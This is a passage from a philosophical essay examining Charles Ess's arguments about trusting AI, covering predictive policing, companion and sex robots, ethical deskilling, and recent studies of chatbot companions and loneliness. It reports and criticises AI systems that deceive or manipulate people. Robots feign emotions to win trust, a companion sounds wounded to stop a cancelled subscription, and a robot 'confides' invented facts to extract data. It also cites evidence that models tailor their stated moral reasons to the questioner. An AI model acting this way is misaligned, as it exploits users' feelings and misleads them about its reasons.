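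The claim that machines are not conscious is also harder to establish. Ess reports "considerable skepticism" that computation can produce consciousness, but this does not prove that it can't. He cites a 2015 work by Bringsjord and colleagues about robots that pass human tests of self-consciousness. In his 2016 abstract, he took from it a comparison between such robots and zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that behave like people but experience nothing. If zombies are possible, no behaviour could prove that a machine is conscious, and Ess likewise cannot show from a machine's behaviour that it isn't.

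Ess also calls artificial agents "the disembodied other par excellence". Engineers can give an agent a physical presence, such as a robot that brings someone a cup of tea, but the bodies in Løgstrup's account of trust can suffer and die. A manufacturer can replace a robot's arm and copy its memory to another machine, while a nurse who hurts her back may never work again. Giving a machine a body therefore does little to meet Ess's condition as he intends it. It might still help by giving the machine experience of the physical situations that models now judge badly.

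It is less obvious why the trusted party must be vulnerable. When a couple leave their baby with a sitter, the risk that matters is to them and the baby. Religious believers say they trust God, though few of them think God depends on anyone. Ess could answer that people who can be hurt know from their own lives what they are asking of each other. This is a good reason to expect better care from them, but it does not show that only they could provide it.

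### Pre-emptive policing

Ess applies the distinction between trust and reliance to pre-emptive policing, a case from the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt. Police departments collect personal data from social media and other databases, and software searches the data for patterns to predict who is likely to commit a crime, so that police can intercept them before they do.

Hildebrandt's objection starts from modern law, whose authority rests on written texts that anyone can study, interpret and try to change. Due process also lets an accused person contest how others "read" him. Predictive software takes this chance away, because it builds evidence out of sight, by methods that even its makers do not fully understand.

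Such software might flag a young man who has bought two cheap phones, knows someone with a conviction for burglary, and has driven past the same warehouse on four nights in a week because he delivers bread to the canteen next door. If a detective had put these facts together, the man's lawyer could ask her in court why they seemed suspicious, and the man could explain the deliveries. But if the software has combined them with thousands of other details into a single score, he does not know what he needs to explain.

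Ess adds that gathering and weighing evidence depends on people trusting and mistrusting one another, which software cannot do. He accepts that people may have to rely on such systems, ideally in circumstances they understand well and control tightly.

This addition is weaker than Hildebrandt's own point. A breathalyser cannot take part in trusting relationships either, but a court can fairly use its readings if the defence can check how it works and when someone last calibrated it. An anonymous informer is human, but his evidence would be unfair for much the same reason as the score, because nobody can question him. The young man is wronged because he cannot answer the accusation, and this would be just as true if machines could be trusted.

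Dorobantu and Wilks argue in *Moral Orthoses* that machine learning is ethically inscrutable, but not in a way very different from human behaviour. A detective, for example, may not know why a face struck her as suspicious. But a court can question her under oath and give her hunch no weight. Software that gives reasons on request would not necessarily put the young man in the same position. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the questioner's perceived identity, so the reasons he received might not be those behind the score.

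In his 2025 essay, Ess expects this kind of problem to spread. Unless the AI "bubble" bursts within a year or two, he writes, AI will increasingly replace judges in court, referees in sport, and officials who decide who qualifies for healthcare or compensation. As a warning, he cites COMPAS, a program used in parole decisions, which he counts among the well-documented failures. The essay is mainly about what happens to people's own judgment when they hand decisions over to machines, and it does not return to whether anyone could trust such a system.

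## Robotic companions, simulated feeling and the loss of moral practice

Makers of companion robots want their customers to feel cared for, whereas a parole board that uses COMPAS does not suppose that the program cares what happens to the prisoner. Ess objects that robotic companions deceive people, because they display emotions they do not have and people respond with real ones. He also objects that people learn love, friendship and care by practising them with each other, and may lose these abilities if they turn to machines instead. Either objection could hold without the other. For example, a robot that regularly reminded its owner that it felt nothing would not deceive her, but she might still come to prefer it to her friends.

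### Levy's forecast of robot lovers

Ess developed much of this in reply to David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* appeared in 2007. *Digital love and sex?* reports Levy's promise that by 2050 robots will offer "great sex, 24/7" and enough emotional engagement for people to fall in love with them and want to marry them.

Levy's case is partly humanitarian. He wrote that "almost everyone wants someone to love, but many people have no one", and he thought robots could meet that need. Van Grunsven (2022), in *Anticipating Sex Robots*, quotes his claim that a robot would recognise its owner's needs better than a human partner, and that no selfishness would stop it from meeting them. It could also measure the friction in a conversation and adjust it to the owner's taste.

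Levy also thought the affection could be genuine. He argued that if a robot behaves in every way as though it likes you, you can safely assume that it does, partly because there is no evidence to the contrary. He has a point, since people judge each other's feelings by behaviour too. But they also know that other people have bodies and histories like their own, and that no company designed them to say "I love you". If a manufacturer builds a robot to say this because customers will pay for it, the robot will do so whether or not it feels anything, so the words are weak evidence of affection. Matt McMullen, the head of the sex-robot company Realbotix, has described the aim as giving customers the "illusion" of sentience.

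### Simulated feeling and deception

Ess takes the argument about deception from Sullins (2012), in *Robots, Love, and Sex*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People readily treat objects as though they had minds, and readily care for creatures of other species.
2. They also believe displays of love on slight evidence.
3. Engineers can therefore win people's affection with machines that feel nothing.
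4. To do this is to exploit weaknesses that evolution has left in people, which is disrespectful of their agency.
5. So it is wrong.

For the first point, Sullins mentions the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet that people spent many hours feeding. For the second, he cites research by the psychologists Gilbert and Jones, whose subjects took "I love you" as sincere even when it followed a plea such as "just tell me that you love me".

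In his 2020 chapter, Ess connects this with trust. A robot's nods, gaze and tone of voice can easily fool people into believing, and even feeling, that it has emotions. Ess calls using such signals to win trust "design for affective trust". He says it would be the height of deception and would violate any trust that already existed.

On Ess's account nobody can trust a robot, so a robot cannot betray anyone. Its designers and sellers can, because they know that customers normally take expressions of feeling as signs of care, and they make and sell a robot that produces those expressions without caring. A care home that hired actors to pose as the residents' grandchildren would wrong the residents in much the same way, even if the actors were kind.

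Van Grunsven argues that philosophers who ask whether sex robots will be good companions overlook that the robots are, technically, systems that collect intimate data. Levy expected robots to disclose invented personal facts so that their owners would disclose real ones. If a man tells his robot about his drinking because it has "confided" in him, the manufacturer may also receive that information.

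Many owners presumably know that their robot is a machine, however warmly it speaks to them. It is hard to see how the robot has deceived them if they have no false beliefs about it.

Ess could reply that the feelings can persist without the belief. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died, and an owner may know what her robot is and still feel hurt when it ignores her. But then the better objection is that the designers manipulate her, and manipulation is harder to condemn in every case, because novelists also manipulate readers' feelings and readers are glad of it.

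How much harm simulated feelings do depends largely on what they lead people to do. If a companion sounds wounded whenever its owner tries to cancel her subscription, the company is using her affection against her. A robot seal that calms a frightened patient may do nothing but good, even if the patient has dementia and thinks the seal is alive, and so is more thoroughly deceived than the subscriber.

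Sullins would allow affectionate robots that express moods in a recognisably mechanical way, but he is much more wary of those that imitate people closely enough to confuse users. He also says designers should not build machines that intentionally lie to users to manipulate them. He answers the objection that human lovers lie to each other all the time by saying that lying is not right just because it is common.

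### What a robot lover would lack

In his 2016 conference abstract, Ess used a 1975 essay by the philosopher Sara Ruddick to explain what Levy's robots could not give. Ruddick calls sex "complete" when each partner desires the other and wants the other to welcome that desire. Both must be conscious, and their feelings must be real. Wanting a response that only the other person can give encourages each to see the other as free, and so as an equal who deserves respect.

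A robot without consciousness or desire cannot take part in this. It can say yes, but that means little if it could not have wanted to refuse. Ess adds that a lover needs practical wisdom to judge what a gesture means at a particular moment, and he doubts that machines can have such wisdom.

Ruddick knew that people seldom meet her conditions, and she thought sex could be good without being complete. For example, one partner may be much keener than the other, and the two can still treat each other with respect. Ess agrees and adds that sex with a robot could be good too, for instance in therapy or for people whose disabilities make it hard to find a partner. His argument counts against Levy's suggestion that a robot could match or surpass a human lover, but it is not a case for prohibition. It also applies only while robots feel nothing. *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* points out that if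 mutual love with a robot were possible, it could ease the worry that sex robots spread objectifying attitudes.

### Losing moral abilities through lack of practice

Ess's other objection would apply even to owners who knew that the robot's feelings were simulated. He takes it from Vallor, who uses the term **ethical deskilling** for the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. In a 2011 article on care robots, she observed that philosophers had discussed how such robots would affect the people who receive care, but had neglected the value of caring to those who give it. Caring for other people teaches carers to notice what they need and to feel with them, and a carer who hands the work to a machine may not learn this.

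Vallor did not conclude that families should refuse the machines. A woman whose father can no longer get out of bed alone might use a robot to lift him. Her back would hurt less, and she might have more patience for his stories. If the robot also listened to the stories, she might never need that patience. The robot could support her as a carer or replace her, depending on which tasks she gave it.

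Ess extends the point to love and friendship, which take patience, perseverance and empathy. People acquire these over many years, and small children have very little of them. A four-year-old who visits an elderly relative improves partly because she wants something from him and he cannot switch her off. Realbotix advertises its robot Harmony as "infinitely patient", and someone who lives with Harmony never has to be patient in return. Sullins likewise fears that people will lose their tolerance for others "who are not preprogrammed to serve our every need".

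In the 2016 abstract, Ess puts the danger more dramatically. If a robot lover is like a zombie, he writes, sexual engagements solely with it "threaten to turn us into one as well". The word "solely" is important, because a widower who talks to a machine at night still gets plenty of moral practice when he minds his grandchildren on Saturdays. A man with no friends has no practice to lose, but a machine that keeps him content may remove his reason to look for friends.

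Defenders of sex robots complain that their opponents rely on fear and extrapolation rather than data, and they are right that hard evidence is scarce. They also say that users can tell a machine from a person. But users who know the difference can still get out of practice at relating to people, just as someone who rides only an exercise bike can lose the nerve to cycle in traffic.

### Mutual vulnerability

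The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has a more hopeful view, in which people and robots develop together by accepting that each is vulnerable to the other. Mackenzie (2018), in *Sexbots*, applies this idea to intimate relationships with imagined robots that are conscious and can suffer. In her example, Jane buys a robot called Zlatan, who is independent enough to leave her and travel the world as an artist. She then orders Stoner, a robot built with so much empathy that he will never leave. She finds him hard to respect and begins to abuse him, and he forgives her because he sees that she is unhappy.

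The story supports Ess's argument about practice. Zlatan can refuse Jane, so she has to learn to let him go, whereas Stoner's devotion gives her practice in cruelty. The story also suggests that Levy's perfectly devoted robots would be hardest to justify if Levy were right about their feelings. Mackenzie thinks people would owe a duty of care to any sentient being they created, and Sullins says that building a slave who wants to be a slave does not excuse the master.

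If robots like Zlatan existed, much of Ess's case against trusting machines would no longer apply, because these robots would have feelings and could choose. But mutual vulnerability is a poor defence of companions that feel nothing, because Jane could break such a machine without hurting it.

By 2022 Ess himself was arguing that people should treat even unfeeling robots with respect, drawing on feminist ethics of care and on views that give everything in existence some basic worth. He wanted partly to keep people from rehearsing a master's attitude to a slave. This fits his concern with practice, since someone who gives a robot contemptuous orders every evening may carry the habit to work. It fits less well with his concern about deception, because people who treat a machine considerately may find it easier to believe that it has feelings. He could answer that people can take great care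 of an object without believing it has feelings, as a violinist does with her violin.

### Evidence from chatbot companions

Chatbots now provide some evidence on both arguments, though they lack the bodies that Levy had in mind. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third of the adolescents and young adults in an 11-country survey by the Christian organisation Young Life had an AI companion. Most of these said they could open up to it more easily than to some people close to them. Sullins would expect this if people take the easiest option, but the comparison is only with "some" people close to them, and many people would rather confide in a stranger than in certain relatives.

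Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% had AI companions, roughly four in five of those with companions would still have a close friend offline. Most of them therefore do not have machines as their only partners, which is the situation Ess warns about.

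The link with loneliness is a correlation, and a single survey cannot establish its cause. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots, using chatbots may make teenagers lonely, or something else, such as moving to a new school, may cause both.

In 2025 De Freitas and colleagues reported experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The effect depended especially on whether users felt heard. This is good evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while, as Levy hoped, and it counts against the view that simulated care can bring only simulated benefits. The users felt better even if, as Ess would say, nobody had in fact heard them.

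*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a longer trial, which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. Emotional dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot.

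*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

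That last finding most resembles ethical deskilling, but it also provides the least evidence about causes. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not how long people spent on it, so heavy users may already have been withdrawing from others. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. People who see others less for a month have also not necessarily become less patient or kind. To test Vallor's idea properly, researchers would have to follow people for years and find out how they treated their friends, ideally by asking the friends.

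The trial also bears on the deception argument, because participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Ess might expect this if a warm manner leads people to trust a machine as they would a person, when they can only rely on it. But the researchers did not control how much participants trusted the chatbot, and those who already needed comfort may have been more willing to trust anything that offered it.
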